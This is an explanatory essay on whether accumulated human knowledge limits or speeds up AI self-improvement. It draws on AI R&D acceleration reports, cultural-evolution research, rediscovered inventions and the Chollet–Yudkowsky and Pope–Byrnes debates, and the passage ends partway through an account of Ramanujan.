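# Is accumulated human knowledge a bottleneck or an accelerant for AI self-improvement?

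## What it means for human knowledge to hold AI back or speed it up

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned most of what they can do from material people produced, including books, web pages, computer code, worked answers, and judgements about which of two answers is better. That material draws on accumulated human knowledge, meaning whatever people have worked out and passed on in writing, as unwritten skill, or through tools and institutions. AI companies have trained their models on much of the written part, and now also use those models to help build the next ones.

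A model that has already trained on much of what people have written may still need more human writing to improve. If so, AI progress depends on a supply that people add to slowly, and faster AI research will not change that by itself. If the model can improve without more human writing, each improvement could help produce the next with little new input from outside. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that most of the high-quality human data that could improve a strong model has been used up or soon will be, and that further progress requires a different source of data.

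### How knowledge gets into a language model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. Software splits text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The model learns facts without anyone entering them individually, because storing facts improves its predictions. For example, it can better predict the end of a sentence about the boiling point of water if it has stored the boiling point. Over an enormous amount of text, the model stores a great deal of knowledge in those numbers. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions.

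The volume of discussion around an idea matters as much as the idea. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example of the Transformer, the neural-network design that today's leading models use. Models mastered it from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it in different settings, rather than from the paper that introduced it. A human researcher needs far less material to learn it.

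After pretraining, experts write good answers for the model to imitate, or they compare two of its answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Silver and Sutton argue that human ratings limit what the model can learn, because a rater who reads a plan without seeing it carried out will mark down a good plan that looks wrong. The model therefore cannot learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

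Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model makes many attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The scores can come from human raters or from a verifier, which is a program, proof checker, experiment or judge that determines whether an attempt succeeded. A verifier can let a model learn from far more examples than people have written. AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs, which mathematicians had written over many years in a language a computer can check. It then generated a hundred million more by trying out steps against a proof checker, according to Silver and Sutton.

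This kind of training still relies on human knowledge, but in a different role. People wrote the proof checker and chose its axioms. Forethought describes start-ups that build training environments from real software, where the model must reproduce a program written by human engineers, so the target itself contains their knowledge. Silver and Sutton themselves say that a small amount of human data may enable a large amount of learning without it. It is therefore more useful to ask how much learning each piece of human knowledge enables than whether a system uses any.

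### How AI takes part in making AI

AI companies now hand much of their work to agents, which are programs that use a language model to write code, run it and act on the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation by mid-August.

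These figures measure activity, and Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain. A fixed task is more informative. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

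Agents mostly do not choose the direction of their work. Both companies report that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and over half of the tasks they completed in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. Human expertise therefore still enters the process every day through people directing the agents, rather than through training text.

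It is hard to say exactly how much faster AI progress has become. Staff of METR, an independent evaluation group, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their finding that models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. A doubling is also consistent with human knowledge being either a bottleneck or an accelerant, because Anthropic's researchers were directing the agents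 throughout.

This loop, in which people use AI to make better AI, which is then better at making AI, is usually called recursive self-improvement. Many writers use the term in a stronger sense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* ties it to full automation, with no human intervention, and Anthropic does much the same. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes a closed loop in which each version improves itself more efficiently than the last, leading to an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI ability. The broad sense best suits a question about inputs because it doesn't assume how strong the loop is or what inputs it depends on.

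Because "recursive self-improvement" has various meanings, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a narrower idea, self-sustaining acceleration, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. AI progress has this property if it keeps speeding up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. A self-improvement loop can exist for years without meeting that condition. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) counts repeated optimisation as recursive only if the system also gets better at producing improvements. Wen finds that some systems do this in limited settings, but that no study has established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

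### Bottlenecks, accelerants and a library

A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits the result no matter how much of the other inputs is added. Suppose a research project needs eight days of coding and two days of deciding what to try. An AI that writes the code instantly makes the project five times faster, but deciding what to try is then the bottleneck, and better coding can't speed the project up further. OpenAI expects the same pattern in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' effort.

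Data could play the same role. AI assistance speeds up research, but Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that it does not by itself give a company more chips or data. Whether a shortage of one input limits progress depends on how well the others can substitute for it, and Cunningham and colleagues cite work on both sides of this question for data. Some economists and AI researchers expect a lack of good data to hold capabilities back. Others argue that most progress in algorithms has let developers get more out of the same data, in which case the shortage may never limit progress.

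An accelerant reduces the time or resources needed to reach a given ability but isn't necessary for reaching it. The same input can be an accelerant for one learner and a bottleneck for another, or help at one stage of learning but not the next.

Suppose a mathematician would need forty years to work out everything known about her field by herself, but only five with a library that contains it all (the numbers are invented). The library is an accelerant because it saves her thirty-five years. It doesn't help her find the next theorem, which isn't in any book and takes her two more years of thought. For a reader who can absorb and rearrange what is in the books but can't test new ideas, the library is a bottleneck. Giving that reader more time, or adding a thousand more such readers, won't produce the next theorem.

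Whether human knowledge is a bottleneck or an accelerant therefore depends on which ability is in question and what the learner has besides the books. The example also shows how early progress can mislead forecasters. The mathematician covered known ground eight times faster than she could have alone, but anyone who projected that pace beyond the frontier would have greatly overestimated what she would do in the next decade, even though she kept making progress.

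### Knowledge that is written, unwritten or not yet found

Pretraining uses the part of human knowledge that is publicly written down: web pages, books, papers and open code. Filtering and better selection can get more out of this record, but *Pretraining progress is mostly data* notes that, for the web text behind most open training sets, this amounts to consuming a finite stock. The size of the stock and how soon training could exhaust it are empirical questions.

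Much of what people know has never been published. Some of it is skill that is hard to put into words, such as a researcher's sense of which experiment is worth a month of work. Some is private, like a company's records of how it runs a factory. AI companies can buy part of this knowledge, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts their spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, according to Forethought. But experts are scarce. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world" (red teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses). Forethought is more optimistic, calculating that if a thousand people in an occupation recorded their work for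 four months, they would capture about three hundred years of experience. But raw recordings may not teach a model what an expert knows, and McIntyre warns that rushed data collection yields slop.

Advancing past the frontier of human knowledge means finding facts that nobody knows yet, which an AI can't do by copying what people know. *Human all too human superintelligence requires learning* argues that people might bring AI to human level by teaching it everything they know, but that going further takes exploration and some way to tell whether a new idea works. For a theorem, reasoning and a proof checker may be enough. But Transformer suggests that an AI might have to wait sixty years to learn which medicines slow ageing, because somebody has to run the trial.

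### Needing it then, needing more now, doing without

People often run together three claims that call for different evidence.

One claim is that AI needed human knowledge to get this far. Hardly anyone disputes that AI did rely on it. Silver and Sutton, who want the field to move beyond human data, grant that earlier reinforcement-learning programs mastered board games, video games and simulators but did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world. Large bodies of human text gave language models their breadth.

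Another claim is that AI needs more human knowledge to go further. This is a forecast, and it does not follow from AI's past reliance on human knowledge, because AI could have needed that knowledge to reach its current abilities without needing more to improve on them. The forecast may also hold for some abilities and not others. A computer can check a mathematical proof quickly, but there is no comparable way to check decisions about running a chip factory.

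The boldest claim is that AI could have done without human knowledge altogether. A comment in the forum discussion *Is there a culture overhang* comes close, arguing that reinforcement learning should be able to reinvent a disproportionately large amount of culture from scratch. Even if it could, this might take far more computation than learning from what humans already know. If it took a million times as much, human knowledge would by definition be an accelerant, but AI would still need it in practice.

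It is easy to confuse the claims that an AI system used human knowledge, that it needed that knowledge, and that its successors will need more. AlphaProof started with a stock of human proofs. This does not establish that it had to, and it is no evidence that a successor needs another hundred thousand.

### The two main positions

On one view, AI will keep needing human knowledge, and that need will determine how fast it improves. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that much of what passes for progress in algorithms is really progress in data, which depends on a source of good data. AI research also requires many skills, from designing experiments to running large computing clusters, and Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance group GovAI, told Transformer that each takes real-world experience to learn. Much of that experience exists only in people's heads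 or depends on studies that nobody has run. Models can't simply write the missing material, because they would need that same data to understand the settings it describes. People can make new recordings and demonstrations, but the first round will disappoint, and Reed expects such difficulties to lengthen a takeoff by several years. Few people who hold this view deny that AI will become extremely capable.

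On the other view, human knowledge was a head start. Physics World reports that David Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that AI's deepest question is how it can learn for itself to solve problems, and that supplying it with what humans already know does not answer this. Forethought bases its argument on AI research, which happens on computers, where results are quick to check. AI that is good at this research could find a learning method as data-efficient as the human brain, then learn other occupations from as little experience as a person needs. Forethought concedes two disadvantages: above human level there are no experts left to copy, and techniques that AI invents won't come with millions of tutorials. It expects these to slow an intelligence explosion by less than a factor of two, not to stop it. If successive steps would have taken twelve, six and three months, and each now takes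 50% longer, they take eighteen, nine and four and a half months, so progress still accelerates. This assumes that the slowdown stays the same from one step to the next. If it grows as AI moves further from anything people have written about, the later steps may not get shorter.

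## What people can do without inherited knowledge

People alive today have much the same brains as people who lived 50,000 years ago, but they can do far more. Most of the difference comes from cumulative culture. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on the subject, describes it as a process in which people keep, combine and add to useful changes over generations, until they have technologies that no individual could have created.

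If people can achieve little without inherited knowledge, an AI that has run out of human knowledge to learn from might make little further progress. Nobody can raise people without culture to see what they would invent, so the evidence comes from groups that lacked or lost knowledge they needed, comparisons with apes, and laboratory tasks.

### Explorers who starved where other people lived well

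In 1861 three members of an expedition across Australia, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King, ran out of food at Cooper Creek. The Yandruwandha people who lived there gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern with starchy spore cases. The explorers thought these people inferior and turned down further help. They gathered nardoo themselves, ground it and mixed it with water, as they had seen others do, but they did not roast it first. The raw flour satisfied their hunger but depleted their vitamin B, which probably hastened the deaths of Burke and Wills. King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses this story in his book *The Secret of Our Success*, and *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (Levy, 2016) gives a similar account.

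The men would have struggled to correct this mistake by trial and error. They judged the food by whether it relieved their hunger, and it did. In the first days, they noticed nothing that would have linked their growing weakness to a missing step in the cooking.

Sir John Franklin's two ships became stuck in sea ice at King William Island in the Arctic in 1846. He and all his men died, although this was his fourth Arctic expedition and the Netsilik Inuit regarded the island as rich in resources. A little over fifty years later, Roald Amundsen survived two winters there with help from the Netsilik, who taught him many of the skills he needed.

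Those skills were elaborate. According to Levy, making winter clothing meant hunting caribou, then stretching, scraping and moistening the skins before sewing them into parkas that held in heat but let moisture out. The central Inuit built snow houses that stayed above 10°C inside when it was below −25°C outside, with walls that stayed close enough to freezing that they didn't melt.

The reason for a step often isn't visible in the finished object. *Book Review* (2019), a discussion of Henrich's book, quotes instructions for making an arrow in Tierra del Fuego. The maker ties on two feathers with sinew from the back of a guanaco, a relative of the llama, and a right-handed archer must use feathers from the bird's left wing. A newcomer can't tell which of these details matter, so they can't safely leave any out.

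These disasters are weaker evidence about intelligence than they first appear. The explorers had weeks or a few winters to learn what the local people's ancestors had learned over centuries. Franklin also had more than a hundred men to feed on an island where people normally hunted in small bands. With twenty years and a secure supply of food, some of the explorers might have worked out a good deal. The deaths do show that clever, well-equipped people could not replace the missing knowledge in the time they had.

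### What a group can lose

In *The Cultural Niche* (2011), Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich describe an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of north-west Greenland. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows or the spears they used for fishing, and their numbers declined. They learned to make kayaks again only decades later, after Inuit from Baffin Island reached them in the early 1860s.

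On this account, the survivors knew that kayaks were possible and roughly what they looked like, but went without them for about forty years. They recovered the skill quickly once visitors could show them how to build one. Knowing that a solution exists helps, but it was evidently not enough for them to start making kayaks again.

Henrich had earlier offered a mathematical explanation of such losses in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most copies fall short, by a typical amount α that is larger for harder skills. Luck and experiment spread the results out by an amount β, so a few learners outdo their teacher. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. With N learners, the expected change in skill per generation is

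Δz = −α + β(ln N + 0.577).

Skill grows if this number is positive and decays if it is negative. The break-even group size is e^(α/β − 0.577), so a slightly harder skill can require a much larger group. If a typical copy falls short by seven times the spread (α/β = 7), a group needs about 620 learners to maintain the skill. At eight times the spread, it needs about 1,670.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than ten thousand years ago. Archaeologists have found that over the following millennia, Tasmanians stopped making bone tools and largely stopped eating fish. Henrich argued that a population of a few thousand was too small to keep its harder skills.

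Dwight Read disputed this in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006). He argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools follows environmental risk more closely than population size, so Tasmanians may have had simple tools because simple tools were adequate. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that learners in the model choose the best teacher in the whole population, whereas children in small societies learn many skills from their parents. A larger population helps much less if learners can't choose the best teacher. Vaesen and colleagues also found little support in archaeological and ethnographic data for the predicted link between population size and complexity.

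Some laboratory results favour Henrich. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* cites experiments in which larger or partly connected groups were more likely to build on earlier solutions. But laboratory volunteers can often see everyone's results, which is the assumption Vaesen and colleagues question. The Tasmanian case remains too uncertain to be strong evidence.

Even if the model is right about people, part of it doesn't apply to AI. A developer can copy a trained AI system exactly, so the copy loses no skill, and nothing like the death of an expert can occur as long as the files survive. AI may still need many attempts to discover something new, but it doesn't need a large population to preserve existing skills.

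### Apes, small children and latent solutions

People may be little better than other apes at working things out alone, and differ mainly in how well they learn from each other. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this idea in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent of these right, and orangutans 59 per cent. Other tasks were social, such as following a pointing finger or copying a demonstrated solution. The children got about 74 per cent of these right, and the apes about 35 per cent.

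The children had an advantage on the social tasks because the experimenters were human. The children were also only two and a half, so their equal scores on the physical tasks do not show that adult humans reason about physical things no better than adult chimpanzees. The study supports the narrower conclusion that an unusual ability to learn from others appears early in human life, before any large advantage in physical reasoning.

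Children may copy even when their own reasoning would serve them better. Levy describes an experiment in which an adult pulled in sweets using a rake with its tines down, and many of the sweets slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees turned the rake over to use the more efficient side, while children tended to copy the adult. Copying was less efficient in this case, but it would have saved Burke and Wills, who reasoned that grinding was enough.

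*Ratcheting up the ratchet* (2009), by Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, introduced the term "latent solution" for a behaviour that an individual can work out without having seen anyone else do it, given suitable materials and a reason to try. Researchers test for one by giving the materials to individuals who have never seen the behaviour and observing whether any of them produce it. Tennie and his colleagues argued that most ape traditions are latent solutions, whereas no individual could reinvent much of human technology.

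People can sometimes invent simple technology on their own. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports an experiment in which people with no example to follow built baskets and improved them over repeated attempts by reasoning about what would hold a load. It also notes that a person who finds a discarded tool can sometimes work out how it was made, but that this becomes implausible when the tool's purpose isn't clear from its construction. The volunteers had, however, grown up with baskets. What counts as a latent solution depends on what the individual already knows, and an engineer can work out unaided many things that her ancestors could not have.

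### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Groups can arrive at technologies that no member could have designed. This may happen because each generation understands a little more than the last. *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tests whether that understanding is needed.

The experiment used a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each, which rolled down a sloping track. CNRS, the French national research centre, explains that two things determined its speed. Weights closer to the axle made the wheel easier to turn, and a higher centre of mass at the start gave it more acceleration. Volunteers worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts to speed up the wheel, and the next person in the chain received the last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards everyone predicted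 which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs, with five pairs testing each physical principle.

The wheels got faster along the chains, but scores on the test did not improve. In some chains, people could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but according to Derex and colleagues, this had no noticeable effect on the pace of improvement. Most theories dealt with only one of the two principles, and inheriting such a theory led people to explore fewer arrangements and understand less about the other principle.

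Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the task with ninety people in Gothenburg and disagreed with the original researchers about what it measured. Speeds again rose over the generations. Scores on the ten-pair test were again unrelated to speed, but the quality of people's written theories was related to it, and improved over the first four generations. They concluded that the original test was flawed because volunteers had practised building wheels but then had to compare pictures of them. They also cite an earlier version of the experiment in Lyon, in which François Osiurak and colleagues found that reasoning about how things work was important.

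The wheel had only four weights with twelve positions each, and everyone received a quick, accurate speed after every attempt. With such feedback, a group can improve a lot by keeping what works, even with little insight. The nardoo eaters had no such measurement. Copying may also stop working if circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who has to adapt a technique to new materials or a new task will often need to know why it worked.

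### Whether intelligence resides in civilisation

Several writers have used this kind of evidence to predict what AI will do. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. People owe most of what they can do to accumulated culture, and only a little to individual intelligence.
2. An AI that was merely more intelligent than a person would therefore not be able to do very much more.
3. Language models have already learned from human culture, so they have had the boost that carried humans past other apes.
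4. From here on, AI will advance gradually as people and machines add new knowledge, without another leap of that kind.

The AI researcher François Chollet defended the argument's opening steps in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces its main passages. Chollet held that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in tools, notation, books and other people. In his account, a scientist who makes a breakthrough adds the last step to a process that took decades and involved thousands of others. He argued that no human brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself, so there is no reason to expect a single AI to do so. Civilisation does improve itself, but in his view its progress has been roughly linear.

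Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. His most effective point is that every argument for a mind's dependence on its surroundings also applies to chimpanzees, yet humans became far more capable than chimpanzees. He also argues that human brains are all very similar, so the modest achievements of the cleverest people are little evidence of what a very different mind could do.

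Evidence from apes that grow up with people supports this. Kanzi, a bonobo who lived among researchers from infancy, learned to use hundreds of symbols but never came close to reading a textbook. Culture and the brain's capacity to use it depend on each other. If a mind that can't absorb culture gains little from it, a mind that absorbs it better than people do might gain more from the same books. The evidence from explorers and kayaks doesn't contradict this, because it comes from comparing people who have different knowledge but the same kind of brain.

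Yudkowsky also separates the claim that a mind needs some experience from the claim that it needs a lot. Chollet had argued that a human brain placed in an octopus's body might never learn to use it. Yudkowsky replied that even if a mind needs time to adjust, it could take three days rather than three decades. He cited the program AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge after playing against itself for three days, and suggested that a more general AI could do the same for scientific reasoning. He added that humanity as a whole developed its knowledge without learning it from aliens.

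The step from Go to science is the weakest part of Yudkowsky's reply. A Go program can play millions of games, with a certain result for each, while someone trying to make nardoo safe to eat gets only a handful of attempts and misleading results. Yudkowsky sees these as more and less general versions of the same kind of learning. He may be right, but we still wouldn't know how much slower the harder version would be.

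Crivello and Yudkowsky also dispute Chollet's claim that civilisation has improved linearly, pointing to economic growth, which has been closer to exponential. Yudkowsky accepts that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear, but blames bureaucracy. In response to Chollet's claim that brains were never the bottleneck in AI design, he imagines AI researchers whose minds run a thousand times faster but who can't do new physical experiments. He would expect progress to be perhaps fifty times faster. That estimate is a guess, but it's hard to believe there would be no speed-up.

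Crivello adds that individuals advance the frontier of knowledge. Einstein was a patent clerk when he worked out special relativity, while better-placed physicists did not. But Einstein had a physics degree, and different people have often made the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that such discoveries depend in good part on inherited knowledge. Crivello's stronger point is that an AI, unlike Einstein, can be copied a million times.

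Levy takes a position between Chollet's and Yudkowsky's. He expects machines to become more intelligent than people, but doubts that intelligence alone would let them outcompete us. He argues that human mastery of the world has grown enormously over the past 50,000 years, while human intelligence has probably changed much less. An AI could read everything people have written, but because the world keeps changing, that would soon not be enough, and the AI would have to take part in a culture that continues to grow.

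Levy sees no obstacle to AIs building such a culture themselves, and thinks they might do it better than people. He also expects them to value human company, since groups reason better when their members disagree and humans would supply different views. This prediction is much more speculative, and he admits that AIs might be able to simulate the variety they need. His argument rules out a solitary genius that never adds to its store of knowledge, but not thousands of AI agents that share results, criticise each other's work and keep what succeeds.

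### Whether the human leap could happen again

Forecasters who expect a sudden jump in AI ability often compare it to human evolution. Brains changed slowly for millions of years, and then human abilities rose very quickly by evolution's standards. Some call the AI equivalent a "sharp left turn", meaning a rapid rise in ability across many fields that outpaces the AI's safety training.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humans leapt ahead because they found a way to pass on more of what they learned, and that AI training lacks a comparable cause. When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost, and only slight genetic changes carry over. Pope supposes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. If culture preserves even a ten-thousandth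 of what each generation learns, knowledge accumulates roughly 100,000 times faster than through genes.

AI developers don't waste learning on anything like that scale. They put most of their computing power into training a few large models, and the training text already contains what earlier generations of people worked out. Pope argues that even if a company could reuse all the computation from its previous model, the gain would be modest, because each new model uses several times more. He therefore sees no reason to expect a comparable leap.

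The numbers are illustrative, and Pope overstates the contrast between humans and other animals, since chimpanzees and whales also pass on some behaviour by learning. But his central point holds up that a jump caused by removing a bottleneck is poor evidence that a similar jump will happen where that bottleneck doesn't exist. Pope thinks AI progress could still accelerate sharply in two ways. AI could contribute more to AI research than people do, or it could gather its own new data, for example by running and analysing biology experiments much faster than human scientists.

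Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, replies that Pope explains how people pass knowledge on but not how they produced it. He argues that progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those without limit. Language models take in and pass on ideas very well, but that is only part of the process. Byrnes says that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. They need no new data, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense, and they get better at this as they work.

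Byrnes argues that this judgement matters more than the supply of experiments, because it determines which experiments are worth doing and what to make of them. He rejects counting the new datasets an AI has collected as a way to measure how far it has moved beyond human knowledge.

Byrnes then imagines a designer who created humans 100,000 years ago, with brains like ours, and left them alone. When she returned, she would find science, nuclear weapons and video games, although nobody had given them better brains or a library. If a future learning algorithm could do what human brains did, it too might keep improving far beyond its training data. Byrnes expects the transition to such systems to be more gradual than a single training run, but thinks it could still transform what AI can do.

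Human history proves that minds can create culture from nothing, but doing so took tens of thousands of years and billions of lives, most of which added little. An AI might do it much faster, though the human example doesn't show how much faster. The mathematicians in the building are a better guide to AI that already has human knowledge. They went in with years of inherited education and needed no more of it to make their contributions.

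In January 2025 Byrnes judged that publicly available models could not yet select ideas and build on them to any significant degree, and noted that AI hadn't proved any long-standing conjecture by itself. AI has since settled long-standing open problems in mathematics. But a computer can check many of the proofs, and no comparable check exists in the fields that concern Byrnes most, such as economics, law and philosophy.

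### Culture overhang

There may be a gap between what human culture contains and what AI has so far done with it. Some people call this gap a culture overhang, and people have based opposite forecasts on the idea.

On one reading, the overhang explains both why AI has improved so fast and why it will slow down. Generations of teachers and writers have used textbooks, notation and worked examples to make knowledge easier for people to learn. A machine that learns in a similar way can get through this material quickly, then slow down at the frontier, like the mathematician who had finished her library. People might then keep up with AI more easily than its early pace suggested.

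On the other reading, models have been trained on accumulated human knowledge but use little of it, much as a person can read a book about common errors of reasoning and go on making all of them. If a system's judgement improved enough to reliably tell the good ideas in its training text from the bad, it might suddenly benefit from all of that knowledge. Byrnes gives this some support when he says that in neuroscience, his field, the data needed to answer a question is often already in published papers that nobody has analysed well.

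The two forecasts are compatible, because a better learner could gain a great deal from existing knowledge and then slow down once it had used that knowledge up. They differ over how much is left to gain, and the human evidence can't settle that. The Inughuit relearned kayak building from people who already knew how, but a model has no such teacher for connections that nobody has noticed. Still, a one-time gain can have lasting effects. If AI research is one of the fields whose literature still holds unused ideas, using them could produce a better learner, which might find more in the same literature.

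## Discoveries made more than once

The Inughuit needed visitors to reintroduce the kayak, but people have often made the same discovery more than once without help. The time they took gives a rough idea of how easily an AI could recover knowledge it was never taught.

### Simultaneous inventions

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist and doesn't depend on any single inventor. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* cites the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers within hours of each other in 1876. It also cites the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959, and the jet engine,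 which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each invented in the 1930s.

The sociologist Robert Merton counted 261 of these "multiples" in 1961 and proposed that every discovery is in principle a multiple, so the discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes his example of Henry Cavendish, who left unpublished many results that other scientists later found without access to his work. Cavendish established in the early 1770s how electric force weakens with distance, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785. Cavendish also found what is now called Ohm's law in 1781, 46 years before Georg Ohm published it.

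Merton thought multiples happen because researchers inherit the same knowledge and work on the same open problems. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus's book on population, as The Technium's *Progression of the Inevitable* points out. The observation that multiples are common has itself been made independently more than once. Merton (1963) noted that historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all pointed this out over the previous century and a half.

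Critics reply that many multiples are not the same discovery. In a 1959 essay, the historian Thomas Kuhn examined a standard example, the conservation of energy. About a dozen people came close to the idea between 1830 and 1850, but he found that they had different parts of it, which looked like one discovery only after later scientists combined them. Similarly, historians have listed 23 people who invented an incandescent bulb before Thomas Edison, but Edison's was one of the first that lasted long enough to be worth buying. Whether all 24 people made the same invention depends on how broadly "bulb" is defined.

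The lists also omit discoveries made only once, so they can't show what share of discoveries would recur. But publication hides potential multiples, because most people stop working on a problem once they read the answer. *Progression of the Inevitable* concedes that proving inevitability convincingly would require running history again.

Even if only some multiples are genuine, they suggest that great intelligence does not speed up discovery by itself. Gray was only hours behind Bell, so a much cleverer inventor in 1876 could hardly have brought the telephone forward at all. One born decades earlier would first have had to do the work on electricity and sound that Bell and Gray both relied on. An AI could do much of this kind of preparatory work, but it would still have to do it, and some of it would consist of experiments.

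### Farming and writing

Bell and Gray lived in the same country and could read the same journals. Peoples who had no contact with one another took far longer to make the same inventions.

People in the Middle East's Fertile Crescent were growing crops by about 11,000 years ago. People in China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America also took up farming independently, though their starting dates span more than five thousand years. Our species had already existed for some 300,000 years. This delay is probably weak evidence that the idea was hard, since people who live by gathering plants know that seeds grow. Richerson, Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that ice-age climates were too dry and too variable for farming to be worthwhile. After the climate changed, unconnected peoples began farming within a period that was short compared with the time humans had lived without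 it.

Fewer societies invented writing independently. Mesopotamians wrote by about 3200 BC, the Chinese by about 1200 BC, and people in Mexico sometime in the first millennium BC. Scholars disagree about whether Egypt, where writing is nearly as old as in Mesopotamia, invented it independently. In each place, writing came thousands of years after farming. The Inca ran an empire without writing, keeping records on knotted cords.

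Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith, took about twelve years to create a writing system for Cherokee. He could not read English, but he knew from seeing settlers write that marks on paper could represent speech. He began around 1809, first trying a separate sign for every word. He gave that up because there were too many to remember, and by 1821 he had a set of about 85 signs for the syllables of Cherokee. He had other advantages over the first Mesopotamian scribes, including paper and printed letters whose shapes he could borrow. Still, knowing that marks can represent speech must account for a good part of the difference between twelve years and several thousand.

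Knowing that kayaks were possible helped the Inughuit much less than knowing that writing was possible helped Sequoyah, probably because a trial kayak used up scarce materials and a bad one could drown its maker. Sequoyah could write down a word and see at once whether someone else could read it.

### Ramanujan's mathematics

Srinivasa Ramanujan, born in southern India in 1887, is the best-documented case of one person rebuilding a large body of knowledge. He had never seen an advanced mathematics book until he was sixteen, when a friend borrowed a *Synopsis* by George Carr, a private tutor, for him. The book lists thousands of theorems, with proofs that are often little more than cross-references, and Ramanujan set out to establish the results for himself. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, who later worked with him, estimated that Ramanujan had seen at most three or four good books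 before he came to England. All were in English, and he could not read French or German, the languages of much of the research he was repeating.

Ramanujan worked largely alone for about ten years, failed his college examinations because he neglected every subject but mathematics, and took a job as a clerk. In January 1913 he sent Hardy pages of theorems without proofs. Hardy (1940), in *Ramanujan*, lists his rediscoveries. As a schoolboy, Ramanujan worked out Leonhard Euler's relations between trigonometric and exponential functions, and was disappointed to learn that they were already in a textbook. He later rediscovered most of the known formal theory of hypergeometric series, a large family of infinite sums, as well as Carl Jacobi's formulas for the number of ways to write an integer as a sum of squares and the central equation of the Riemann zeta function, which connects infinite sums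 to the prime numbers.

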